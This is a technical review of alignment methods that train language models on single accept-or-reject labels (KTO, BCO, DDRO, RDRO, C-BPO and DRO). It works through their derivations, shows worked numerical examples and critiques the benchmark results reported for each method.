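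The proof also treats z0 as fixed, as training does. If z0 were the exact divergence and changed with the policy, it would equal A's log ratio for a policy that always gave A, so A's value would be only 0.5. A mixture of A and B can then have a lower loss when the reference policy very rarely gives A.

By Theorem 4.2, adding a term h(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward of every response doesn't change the best policy or the Bradley-Terry probabilities, but it can change how much people value the responses if their value function is logistic. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference point is 0, their values are 0.73 and 0.50. If h(x) is 2, the values rise to 0.95 and 0.88, but people still prefer the first response 73% of the time.

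The proof keeps the reference point fixed when h(x) is added to the reward. If the reference point were the average reward of responses to that prompt, it would rise by h(x) too, and the values would stay the same. The theorem therefore applies to people with a fixed standard, such as a user whose threshold does not depend on what the model usually writes. The paper offers the theorem as a reason why KTO did especially well with human judges, but the labels in that test came from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which contain no information about h(x).

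### Weights that favour gains

When one label is much more common than the other, the weights can restore the balance. With n_D accepted and n_U rejected responses, the paper recommends keeping

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten rejected responses for each accepted one, λ_U could be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. After this adjustment, accepted responses count at least as much as rejected ones. Prospect theory would suggest the opposite, since the median person in the gambling experiments gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains.

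Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the range by experiment. They think it works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and they suggest giving rejected responses more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output. The next table shows results from one model trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, with λ_U set to 1. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

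| λ_D | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2.00 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

Equal weights did best on both tests. Giving rejected responses twice the weight of accepted ones, which comes closest to human loss aversion, did worst on BIG-Bench Hard. These results are hard to reconcile with *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), which argues that rejections carry more information than approvals and that KTO's loss-averse weighting reflects this. KTO's default weights are equal, so they are not loss-averse.

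The paper finds that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects results more than any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. It recommends a β of 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have already had supervised fine-tuning, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that have not.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues classify KTO as one of a family of losses they call human-aware losses. Such a loss compares a response's implicit reward with a reference point and passes the difference through a value function. The function must never decrease, and its slope must not increase as gains grow. DPO and the usual form of PPO also belong to this family. In DPO, the value function is log σ and the reference point is the rejected response's implicit reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with hardware-aware software, and they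 do not claim that these losses fully capture how people think.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests whether human-aware losses work better than other losses by comparing two of them, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that are not human-aware. One of these adds a good-or-bad marker to each training response. The other, SLiC, combines a margin loss on pairs with imitation. Across seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, the human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four methods are too few to show that the properties defining human-aware losses caused the difference.

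A simplified version of PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, even though it had no reward model and used a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. This suggested that yes-or-no labels might be enough with a suitable loss, which led to KTO.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues then tested KTO on the same seven models, using GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the dataset's own preferred responses. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO or better at every size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO's responses became much longer and sometimes included whole invented conversations, while KTO's stayed about the same length.

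The largest reported gain came from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback. The table also includes versions of KTO with one part changed.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO, z0 fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
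| KTO, no reference policy | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| KTO, −log σ loss | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |

Changing the shape of the loss to −log σ hurt performance more than removing the baseline did. It erased most of the gain on GSM8K, which suggests that much of KTO's advantage came from ignoring difficult or mislabelled responses. The effect of the baseline is less certain. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 problems, and on a test that small, a four-point difference could easily be chance. KTO did worse than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

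Nearly all the labels in these experiments came from splitting preference pairs and counting the preferred response as accepted and the other as rejected, an assumption the paper calls naive. As in the classifier experiments by Sun and colleagues, the label could not be predicted from the prompt alone.

The researchers ran two tests in which they removed responses from the preference pairs. In the first, they discarded 90% of the accepted responses before training Llama-7B, which left most rejected responses unpaired. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full data. In the second, they kept one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, which cut the training data by 72%. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to the dataset's own response.

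| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no further training | 52.5% |
| DPO | 60.0% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points. In a separate test with human judges, KTO's model won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's won 62.1%.

These results show that KTO doesn't need both responses to a prompt. But every label still came from a comparison, as in Meta's test with one response per prompt, so the results don't show how well KTO works on real thumbs-up data.

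### Later comparisons with DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K's training problems, changing only the training method. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Parameters | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% |

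KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO does not reappear at any model size. In a larger test at 1.5 billion parameters, no alternative to DPO, including KTO, significantly beat it. However, Li used the same learning rate for every method, a fifth of the rate that KTO's inventors recommend, so KTO may have been at a disadvantage. The original experiments also used one rate for all methods.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks KTO tenth of 11 methods on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 by a language model. KTO averaged 8.78 over four models, compared with 9.05 for DPO. Nearly all of that gap came from one Mistral model, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three, their scores were within 0.1 of each other.

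How well KTO works also depends on the task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. When Llama 3.1 8B learned from summaries of Reddit posts without prior fine-tuning, KTO's summaries beat the human-written ones 79% of the time on Reddit but only 41% on news articles, a gap of 38 points that was among the largest in the study. Fine-tuning first on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries reduced the gap to about 6 points but also lowered the Reddit win rate to 61%.

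KTO did better than DPO on safety. When the researchers trained OLMo-3-7B on prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence, 76.5% of its responses were safe after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. They suggest that KTO's separate labels may have helped, but these labels came from the same pairs that DPO used, so the loss is a more likely explanation than the data.

### Extensions to other models and feedback

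KTO needs the probability of a whole response, which is hard to calculate for diffusion language models. These models start with masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel, instead of writing from left to right. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log probability with a lower bound, which it estimates by masking random tokens and measuring how well the model restores them.

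They also replace the mismatched pairs with a simpler baseline that requires no extra computation, the average estimated log ratio of the correctly matched responses in the batch. They prove that it minimizes the noise in the centred scores among baselines shared by the whole batch, but the proof does not cover separate baselines for each prompt. With this baseline, an 8-billion-parameter model beat its original version 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another, as judged by a language model. Removing the baseline lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points in three tests on the first dataset, which is stronger evidence for a baseline than the original GSM8K result.

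Jindal and colleagues also found that losing accepted responses hurt performance much more than losing rejected ones, even after they adjusted the weights. This again supports the emphasis on gains.

Other researchers have adapted KTO to more detailed feedback and to tasks outside language. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds feedback on individual functions to KTO's label for a whole program. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts human-aware losses to continuous control, where a policy makes a long series of decisions and it is hard to tell which ones caused a good or bad result.

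*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which describes how people perceive probability. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the researchers assume that people misjudge a language model's responses in the same way. Their version of KTO limits how much any one token's probability ratio can affect the loss, and regularly updates the reference policy to a recent version of the policy being trained. With a fixed dataset, it performed about as well as ordinary KTO trained on fresh responses from the policy. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy, which requires no theory of how people perceive probability.

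For the tests with fresh responses, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The researchers found that KTO worked better when they labelled the best response to each prompt as accepted and the worst as rejected than when they used fixed cut-offs, accepting every response above one score and rejecting every response below another. They do not explain the difference, but the prompt term may be one reason. With fixed cut-offs, all eight responses to an easy prompt might be accepted and all eight to a hard one rejected. Taking the best and worst gives each prompt one label of each kind.

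## Binary classifier optimization and density-ratio methods

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from DPO's loss, whereas KTO's loss comes from a theory of how people value gambles. The paper's method, BCO, trains the policy as if it were an accept-or-reject classifier. It treats the implicit reward of a response as the log-odds that a person accepts it and uses binary cross-entropy as the loss.

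### A ceiling on DPO's loss

The cross-entropy loss on two separately labeled responses is always higher than DPO's loss on the same pair, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. Let r₁ be the implicit reward of the accepted response to a prompt and r₂ that of the rejected one, and let a = r₁ and b = −r₂.

1. DPO's loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), which equals log(1 + exp(−(a + b))).
2. Cross-entropy is −log σ(a) for the accepted response and −log σ(b) for the rejected one. Together they come to log((1 + exp(−a)) × (1 + exp(−b))).
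3. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−a) + exp(−b). The last two terms are always positive, so the sum of the two cross-entropies exceeds DPO's loss.

Each cross-entropy contains only one response, so developers can calculate it from single-label data.

BCO's cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so a low value guarantees a low DPO loss, but the two losses may be minimized by different rewards. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.10. If a developer splits those choices into accepted and rejected responses, cross-entropy is lowest when A scores 1.10 and B scores −1.10, a gap of 2.20. BCO therefore moves the policy further from the reference policy at the same β. The gap doubles because the pairs were split, and it would not double if people judged each response against a fixed threshold.

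### Shifting the rewards

BCO subtracts a baseline, δ, from every implicit reward before applying the logistic function. The upper bound still holds because δ cancels in r₁ − r₂, but the bound's value changes. The excess in step 3 becomes exp(δ − r₁) + exp(r₂ − δ). The product of these two terms doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (r₁ + r₂) / 2.

If the implicit rewards are 3 and 1, DPO's loss is 0.127. The table shows the ceiling for several values of δ.

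| δ | Loss on accepted response | Loss on rejected response | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 1.313 | 1.362 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.820 |

The shift also balances the gradients. With δ at 0, the gradient pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.73 and the accepted one up with a weight of only 0.05, leaving out the factor β. With δ at 2, both weights are 0.27.

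Single-label data doesn't contain the two rewards needed to find the midpoint for each prompt. BCO therefore sets δ halfway between the average implicit reward of all accepted responses and that of all rejected ones. It keeps a moving average so that δ doesn't jump from batch to batch. Unlike KTO's baseline, δ uses responses matched with their own prompts and can be negative.

A single δ for the whole dataset can be wrong for every prompt. Suppose a second prompt has implicit rewards of 0 and −2. Its midpoint is −1 and the first prompt's is 2, so the shared δ is their average, 0.5. The upper bound on DPO's loss is then 1.053 for both prompts, instead of the 0.627 that each prompt's own midpoint would give, although the loss itself is still 0.127 for each.

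The prompt term β log Z(x) also remains. The reward is the best policy's implicit reward plus β log Z(x), so an acceptance threshold of t on the reward corresponds to a baseline of t − β log Z(x) for the implicit reward, and this baseline varies with the prompt. In the earlier example, β log Z(x) was 2 for the easy prompt and 0.49 for the hard one. If users had a threshold of 1 for both, the baselines would have to be −1 and 0.51.

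### When the two labels come from different prompts

The proof compares an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt. Averaging the losses on accepted and rejected responses separately gives the same result only if both sets of responses come from the same mix of prompts. User feedback rarely meets this condition. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing prompts and most thumbs-down on coding prompts. This mismatch also misleads a reward model trained on such labels.

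Jung and colleagues correct the mix of prompts by giving each rejected record the weight p⁺(x) / p⁻(x), where p⁺(x) is the fraction of accepted records that have prompt x and p⁻(x) is the fraction of rejected records that do. They assume that, for a given prompt, either set could have contained the same responses. The table shows the weights applied to the earlier example, in which users accepted 900 of 1,000 responses to writing prompts and 400 of 1,000 to coding prompts.

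| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted records | 69% | 31% |
| Share of rejected records | 14% | 86% |
| Weight of each rejected record | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Share of rejected records after weighting | 69% | 31% |

After weighting, the type of prompt no longer predicts the label. Weighting also gives each type of prompt a rough baseline by subtracting that type's log-odds of acceptance from each response's best score. Users accepted 40% of responses to coding prompts overall, 45% of those with code and 20% of those without. Without the weights, the best scores relative to δ are −0.82 for responses with code and −2.01 for those without, so training makes both kinds of response less likely. With the weights, the scores are 0.21 and −0.98, so training favours responses with code.

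To estimate the weights, the researchers turn each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model, then train a logistic regression to predict whether the prompt came from an accepted or a rejected record. The predicted odds equal the required ratio if the two sets are the same size. Otherwise, the odds must be multiplied by the number of rejected records and divided by the number of accepted ones.

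The weights fail for prompts that appear in only one class. If a kind of prompt has only rejections, those records get a weight of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If it has only acceptances, there are no rejected records to reweight. Single-label data is an extreme case because most prompts appear only once. A classifier that recognized every individual prompt would give every rejected record a weight of zero, so the method needs a classifier that groups similar prompts.

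Even where the classes overlap, large weights make the estimates noisier. In the example, 100 rejected writing records carry most of the total weight, so the 700 rejected records provide about as much information as 202 equally weighted ones.

### How BCO performed

The 2024 experiments first used paired datasets, which need no reweighting because every prompt has both an accepted and a rejected response. GPT-4 judged the results. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. Plain cross-entropy also did worse than DPO, but adding the reward shift made it perform about as well. The shifted version beat DPO with the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 on the Anthropic data and with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

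A second test deliberately used different mixes of prompts for accepted and rejected responses. Some prompts had both kinds of response. The others came from two tasks, with only accepted responses for one task and only rejected responses for the other. When a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse on the task with extra rejected responses than it was before training, while weighted BCO still improved the model on that task.

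The third test was closer to real feedback. The researchers took one model's responses from UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The table shows how often StableLM's responses then beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With prompt weights | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

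These labels are a better test than split pairs because acceptance rates differed between tasks, as they do in user feedback. But the same AI grader applied the same cut-off everywhere, so the test does not cover users with different thresholds. The result also depends on how well the classifier estimates the weights. With a single logistic regression instead of an average of eight, BCO's win rate was 14.6%. Weighting the accepted records instead of the rejected ones worked best on one dataset but worse than no weighting on another.

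Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the evaluation to four base models and three datasets for the conference version of the paper. BCO again performed about as well as DPO on pairs and also worked on a dataset of five-point ratings from real users' queries.

Developers also combine BCO with DPO. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) proposes *mixed preference optimization* for models that process images and text. This method adds three losses. DPO widens the gap between two responses, BCO pushes each one above or below a common level, and an imitation loss keeps the preferred response likely. The mixture performed better overall than the imitation loss combined with only DPO or only BCO. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) and *RiverONE* (2026) describe vision-language models trained with this mixture. For single labels, Hugging Face's widely used TRL training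 library includes BCO, and the *TRL documentation* recommends the prompt weights when accepted and rejected prompts differ a lot.

### Learning the distribution of accepted responses

Density-ratio methods do not assume any hidden reward. They compare how common a response is among accepted responses with how common it is elsewhere. For a given prompt, let p⁺(y | x) be the distribution of accepted responses and p⁻(y | x) the distribution of rejected ones. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

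π_ref(y | x) = α p⁺(y | x) + (1 − α) p⁻(y | x)

The mixture assumes that people accept a share α of the reference policy's responses. DDRO aims to make the trained policy equal to p⁺. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) introduce RDRO, which keeps this assumption and goal but estimates a different ratio.

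Suppose the reference policy gives response A half the time and response B the other half, and people accept A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. The overall acceptance rate, α, is then 0.75.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference policy's responses | 50% | 50% |
| Share of accepted responses, p⁺ | 60% | 40% |
| Share of rejected responses, p⁻ | 20% | 80% |
| DDRO's ratio, p⁻ / p⁺ | 0.33 | 2 |
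| RDRO's ratio, p⁺ / π_ref | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Both methods express their ratio in terms of the policy being trained, then fit it with a form of logistic regression. When the fit is exact, the policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time.

### Why DDRO's ratio is unstable

DDRO's ratio has no upper limit. With α still at 0.75, a response that people accept only 1% of the time has a ratio of 297, and one that nobody accepts has an infinite ratio. Takahashi and colleagues point out that accepted and rejected responses often have little overlap, so extreme ratios are likely.

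The way DDRO expresses the ratio causes trouble at the other end too. Replacing p⁺ with the policy π and solving the mixture equation for the ratio gives

g = (π_ref / π − α) / (1 − α)

The loss is log(1 + g) for an accepted response and log(1 + 1/g) for a rejected one. As π approaches π_ref / α, g approaches zero and the loss on a rejected response becomes infinite. Just beyond that point, g is negative and this loss is undefined.

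Higuchi and Suzuki saw gradient spikes while training with DDRO and suppressed them by passing each loss through log σ, which flattens large values. Takahashi and colleagues object that this changes the objective, so the guarantee proved for the original loss no longer covers the method used in practice.

RDRO's ratio can't exceed 1/α. The mixture equation makes π_ref at least α p⁺, so no response can be more than 1/α times as common among accepted responses as under the reference policy. Its loss uses the log ratio T = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)):

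(1 + α) × log(1 + exp(T)) − T if the person accepted the response

(1 − α) × log(1 + exp(T)) if the person rejected it

Training averages each loss over its own class and adds the two averages. The slope of the first loss is (1 + α)σ(T) − 1. This slope is negative at first, so training raises the response's probability. It reaches zero when σ(T) = 1/(1 + α), or equivalently exp(T) = 1/α, and above that point training on the same accepted label lowers the probability. DPO and BCO have no such stopping point for a response that always gets the same label.

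This strict limit replaces the KL penalty. With α at 0.39, as in one of the experiments, an accepted response can become at most 2.6 times as likely as under the reference policy. A 200-token response reaches that limit if each token becomes about 0.5% more likely.

### What statistical consistency promises

An estimation method is statistically consistent if its result converges to the true target as the amount of data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki argue that DPO is not consistent because a Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle of preferences, however much data it is trained on. Their own proof does not rely on any assumption about how people choose, and neither does RDRO's. If the mixture assumption holds and the network can represent p⁺, the policy converges to p⁺.

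But p⁺ does not maximize the acceptance rate. In the example, training raises the rate only from 75% to 78%, while always giving A would raise it to 90%. The target still includes B because people often accept it. The methods work better when facts determine whether a response is acceptable. If people always accept some responses and always reject the rest, p⁺ contains only acceptable ones.

These methods can handle cyclic preferences only because their training target does not represent cycles. In the earlier 60% cycle, each response wins half the time. If a developer labels the winners as accepted and the losers as rejected, the two groups have the same distribution, so training changes nothing.

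Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone is simpler and also converges to p⁺, provided that the network can represent it, and it does not require a mixture assumption. The case for density-ratio methods therefore depends on rejected responses helping when data is limited. The benchmark tables in the two papers compare density-ratio methods with other preference methods, not with supervised fine-tuning on accepted responses.

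The proofs are of little use for estimating how much data is enough. Both bounds shrink like one over the square root of the number of records, but DDRO's is multiplied by 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p⁺ gives to any response it can produce. If p⁺ can produce a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5, this factor is at least about 10^60. RDRO's bound doesn't include the factor, which is a large theoretical improvement.

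Even so, both theorems measure error by the squared difference between two probabilities. If neither the policy nor p⁺ gives any response a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 10^−12, even if their typical responses are very different. Long responses nearly always have tiny probabilities, so a small error does not show that the policy's responses resemble those drawn from p⁺.

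### One acceptance rate for every prompt

The mixture assumption uses the same α for every prompt, which amounts to assuming that the prompt term is constant. If people accept response y to prompt x with probability q(x, y), then

p⁺(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × q(x, y) / α(x)

where α(x) is the acceptance rate for that prompt. This is the formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning, with β equal to 1, log q(x, y) as the reward and α(x) as Z(x). DPO cancels Z(x) by comparing two responses, while DDRO and RDRO replace it with a single number.

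In the writing and coding example, the overall acceptance rate is 65%. The unrestricted minimum of RDRO's loss would multiply the probability of each response by q / 0.65. The new probabilities would add up to 138% for writing prompts, where q averages 0.9, and to 62% for coding prompts.

A policy's probabilities must add up to 100%, so it can't match these targets exactly. On coding prompts, training would push the probability of responses with code toward 0.69 times its reference value, and the probability of those without code toward 0.31 times. With the correct α of 0.4, the factors would be 1.125 and 0.5, and training would raise the probability of responses with code.

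Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance rates may vary between prompts in both of their datasets. They suggest estimating α(x) with a small model, much as BCO estimates its prompt weights. RDRO's performance depended little on which single value of α they chose, but that does not show how much a separate value for each prompt would help.

The assumption also requires the labelled responses to come from the reference policy. A company that trains on feedback about its own chatbot can meet this condition, but the experiments did not meet it, because they trained Qwen and Llama models on existing datasets of other models' responses.

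### Results for DDRO and RDRO

Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after training on about 15,700 records, with one labelled response per prompt.

| Model | KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.2% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 7.9% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
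| Llama 3, 3 billion | 9.9% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.3% | 15.7% | 17.3% |

RDRO's lead was statistically significant for both Llama models. It largely disappeared on a second dataset, which had an accepted and a rejected response for every prompt. With the larger Llama model, RDRO scored 17.1% on this dataset, DDRO 17.3% and KTO 13.9%. DPO, trained on the same responses as pairs, scored higher than RDRO with both Qwen models (12.4% against 8.8% for the larger one) but lower with both Llama models (16.0% against 17.1% for the larger one).

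KTO's low scores may be partly due to the settings. Takahashi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, a tenth of what Higuchi and Suzuki used for KTO. In Higuchi and Suzuki's AlpacaEval test, with older models and a different judge, KTO beat DDRO by about 14 to 15 points on all four models. This is by far the largest difference between the two methods in their results, though they call it a slight advantage. DDRO did better on truthfulness and usually on school mathematics. With LLaMA 7B, it solved 9.9% of the mathematics problems, compared with 8.2% for BCO and 5.9% for KTO.

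The evidence that RDRO is more stable than DDRO is stronger than the evidence that either is better than a well-tuned KTO. During training, RDRO needed no added correction to avoid the gradient spikes of the original DDRO, and its policy stayed closer to the reference policy than the corrected DDRO's did.

### Learning one person's preferences

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* uses BCO's loss to adapt a model to one user without asking for any accept-or-reject labels. It treats the user's own texts as accepted and other users' texts as rejected. DPO can't use this data directly, because different people rarely write in response to the same prompt.

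Other users' product reviews are also grammatical, relevant and informative, so a model trained to treat them all as bad may lose these qualities. C-BPO therefore treats other users' texts as positive-unlabelled data, in which a share κ would also suit the target user, and corrects for this share in three steps.

1. Calculate L_other, the average loss from labelling other users' texts as rejected. It mixes a share κ of suitable texts with a share 1 − κ of unsuitable ones.
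2. Calculate L_own, the average loss from labelling the user's own texts as rejected. This stands in for the loss on the suitable texts.
3. Estimate the loss on the unsuitable texts as (L_other − κ × L_own) / (1 − κ), and use zero if the result is negative.

If L_other is 1.2, L_own is 2.0 and κ is 0.3, the corrected loss is 0.86. The researchers estimate κ from how similar the users' past texts are. They also keep separate moving averages of the implicit rewards for the user's texts and the other texts, and set δ halfway between the two averages. If the user's texts average 3 and nine times as many other texts average 1, δ is 2, whereas averaging over all the texts would give 1.2.

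The researchers trained Mistral-7B on five writing tasks and used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words its output shared with the user's actual text.

| Training | Reviews | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the user's own texts | 0.319 | 0.203 |
| KTO | 0.298 | 0.191 |
| BCO | 0.315 | 0.197 |
| DPO with generated negative examples | 0.335 | 0.205 |
| C-BPO | 0.353 | 0.215 |

On all five tasks, C-BPO scored highest, and KTO and BCO scored below simple imitation. When the other texts came from the most similar users, KTO and BCO did worse than with randomly chosen users, and C-BPO needed a larger κ. Both results support the explanation that uncorrected training penalizes what users have in common.

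However, a response can share words with a user's past writing without satisfying that user, who may want a chatbot to write differently. The prompt can also still predict the label. If one user reviews only cameras and the others review books, the model can learn to separate their reviews by subject without learning anything about style. Subtracting a fixed share of the loss does not correct this, because κ is the same for every prompt.

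## Estimating a baseline for each prompt

KTO and BCO compare responses to many prompts against one shared number, and density-ratio methods assume that every prompt has the same acceptance rate. Richemond and colleagues' direct reward optimization (DRO) instead trains a second network to estimate the prompt term.

### Learning the term that pairs cancel

For the best policy, the reward equals the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). DRO calls β log Z(x) the value of the prompt, V(x), and moves it to the other side:

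r(x, y) − V(x) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DRO's loss for each record is half the squared difference between the two sides, with the policy in training in place of π*:

loss = ½ × (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))²

A thumbs-up can count as a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The value network takes only the prompt x as input and outputs V(x). Training moves V(x) towards the average value of reward minus implicit reward across the recorded responses to x. Training also updates the policy to make a response more likely if its reward is higher than V(x) plus its current implicit reward, and less likely if it is lower.

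Richemond and colleagues prove in three steps that training the two networks together has only one best solution if the model that generated the recorded responses can produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy.

1. The best policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) make every squared term zero, so nothing can have a lower loss.
2. Any other solution with zero loss must satisfy the equation for every response. Its policy is therefore π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / exp(V(x) / β).
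3. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Only one value of V(x) achieves this, β log Z(x), so there is also only one policy.

Step 3 uses every possible response to the prompt, but single-label data usually contains only one. If β is 1 and the only recorded response has a reward of 1, the loss is zero when V(x) is 1 and the policy hasn't changed. It is also zero when V(x) is 0 and the response has become 2.7 times as likely. This one response isn't enough to determine V(x), so the value network has to estimate it using what it has learned from similar prompts.

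With yes-or-no labels, the squared loss is lowest when V(x) plus the implicit reward equals the probability of acceptance, so DRO in effect treats that probability as the reward. V(x) absorbs anything that shifts the acceptance probabilities of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. But an acceptance threshold acts inside the logistic function, so it also changes the differences between those probabilities. The strict person in the earlier example accepted the two responses 38% and 27% of the time. Someone with a threshold of −5 would accept them 99.6% and 99.3% of the time, so DRO would have almost no difference to learn from.

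### Why recorded responses need the right baseline

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it learns from, and a baseline only reduces noise. DRO's baseline also affects the direction of training, because the responses may come from another model.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which users always accept. The policy produces each half the time, but 80% of the records contain A. Without a baseline, every record raises the probability of its response, so A becomes more likely than B because it appears more often. If the baseline V(x) is 1, the reward minus the baseline is zero for both, and the policy doesn't change. If the policy had written the responses, A and B would have appeared equally often, and their effects would have cancelled on average with any baseline.

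Richemond and colleagues also work out how errors in V(x) affect the policy. If V(x) is too low, the policy favours responses that are common in the data relative to its own output, and if it is too high, the policy avoids them. The size of the effect depends on how far off V(x) is and on how much the policy's probabilities differ from those in the data, and it is multiplied by 2/β. If β is 0.1, V(x) is off by 0.05, and no response is more than twice as likely under the policy as in the data, their bound allows a response's probability to be up to 2.7 times too high or too low. A constant baseline gives the best policy if the correct value is the same for every prompt.

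### One accept label on an easy and a hard prompt

Suppose users always accept some responses and always reject the rest. The reference policy writes acceptable responses 90% of the time for an easy prompt and 20% of the time for a hard one. The table uses β = 1 and shows the loss's target multiplier for a response's probability, first with the correct V(x) for each prompt and then with a shared baseline of 0.615, the average of the two V(x) values.

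| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct V(x) | 0.935 | 0.295 |
| Accepted response, separate baselines | × 1.07 | × 2.02 |
| Accepted response, shared baseline | × 1.47 | × 1.47 |
| Rejected response, separate baselines | × 0.39 | × 0.74 |
| Rejected response, shared baseline | × 0.54 | × 0.54 |

With separate baselines, an accept label on the easy prompt changes the response's probability little, because nearly everything the model writes there is acceptable. The same label on the hard prompt doubles the response's probability. With a shared baseline, the label would multiply the response's probability by 1.47 on either prompt. This is impossible on the easy prompt, because the total probability of acceptable responses would rise from 90% to 132%.

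If the recorded responses came from the reference policy, the best compromise with the shared baseline gives acceptable responses 95% of the time on the easy prompt and 51% on the hard one. The correct figures for this β are 96% and 40%. The policy produces more acceptable responses to the hard prompt by moving further from the reference policy than the developer chose to allow. A developer who wanted more acceptable responses could lower β, which would increase them on both prompts.

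### How DRO compared with KTO

Richemond and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models, on UltraFeedback. Another language model, PaLM 2, chose between the trained models' responses.

| Win rate | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

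DRO clearly beat KTO, since the margins of error on the direct comparisons are about one point, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the baseline. DRO learned from UltraFeedback's numerical ratings, while KTO received only a yes-or-no label for whether each rating was above the batch average. This cut-off would tend to label most responses to easy prompts as accepted and most responses to hard prompts as rejected. KTO also performed best with the highest of the three β values tested, 5, so an even higher value might have narrowed the gap.

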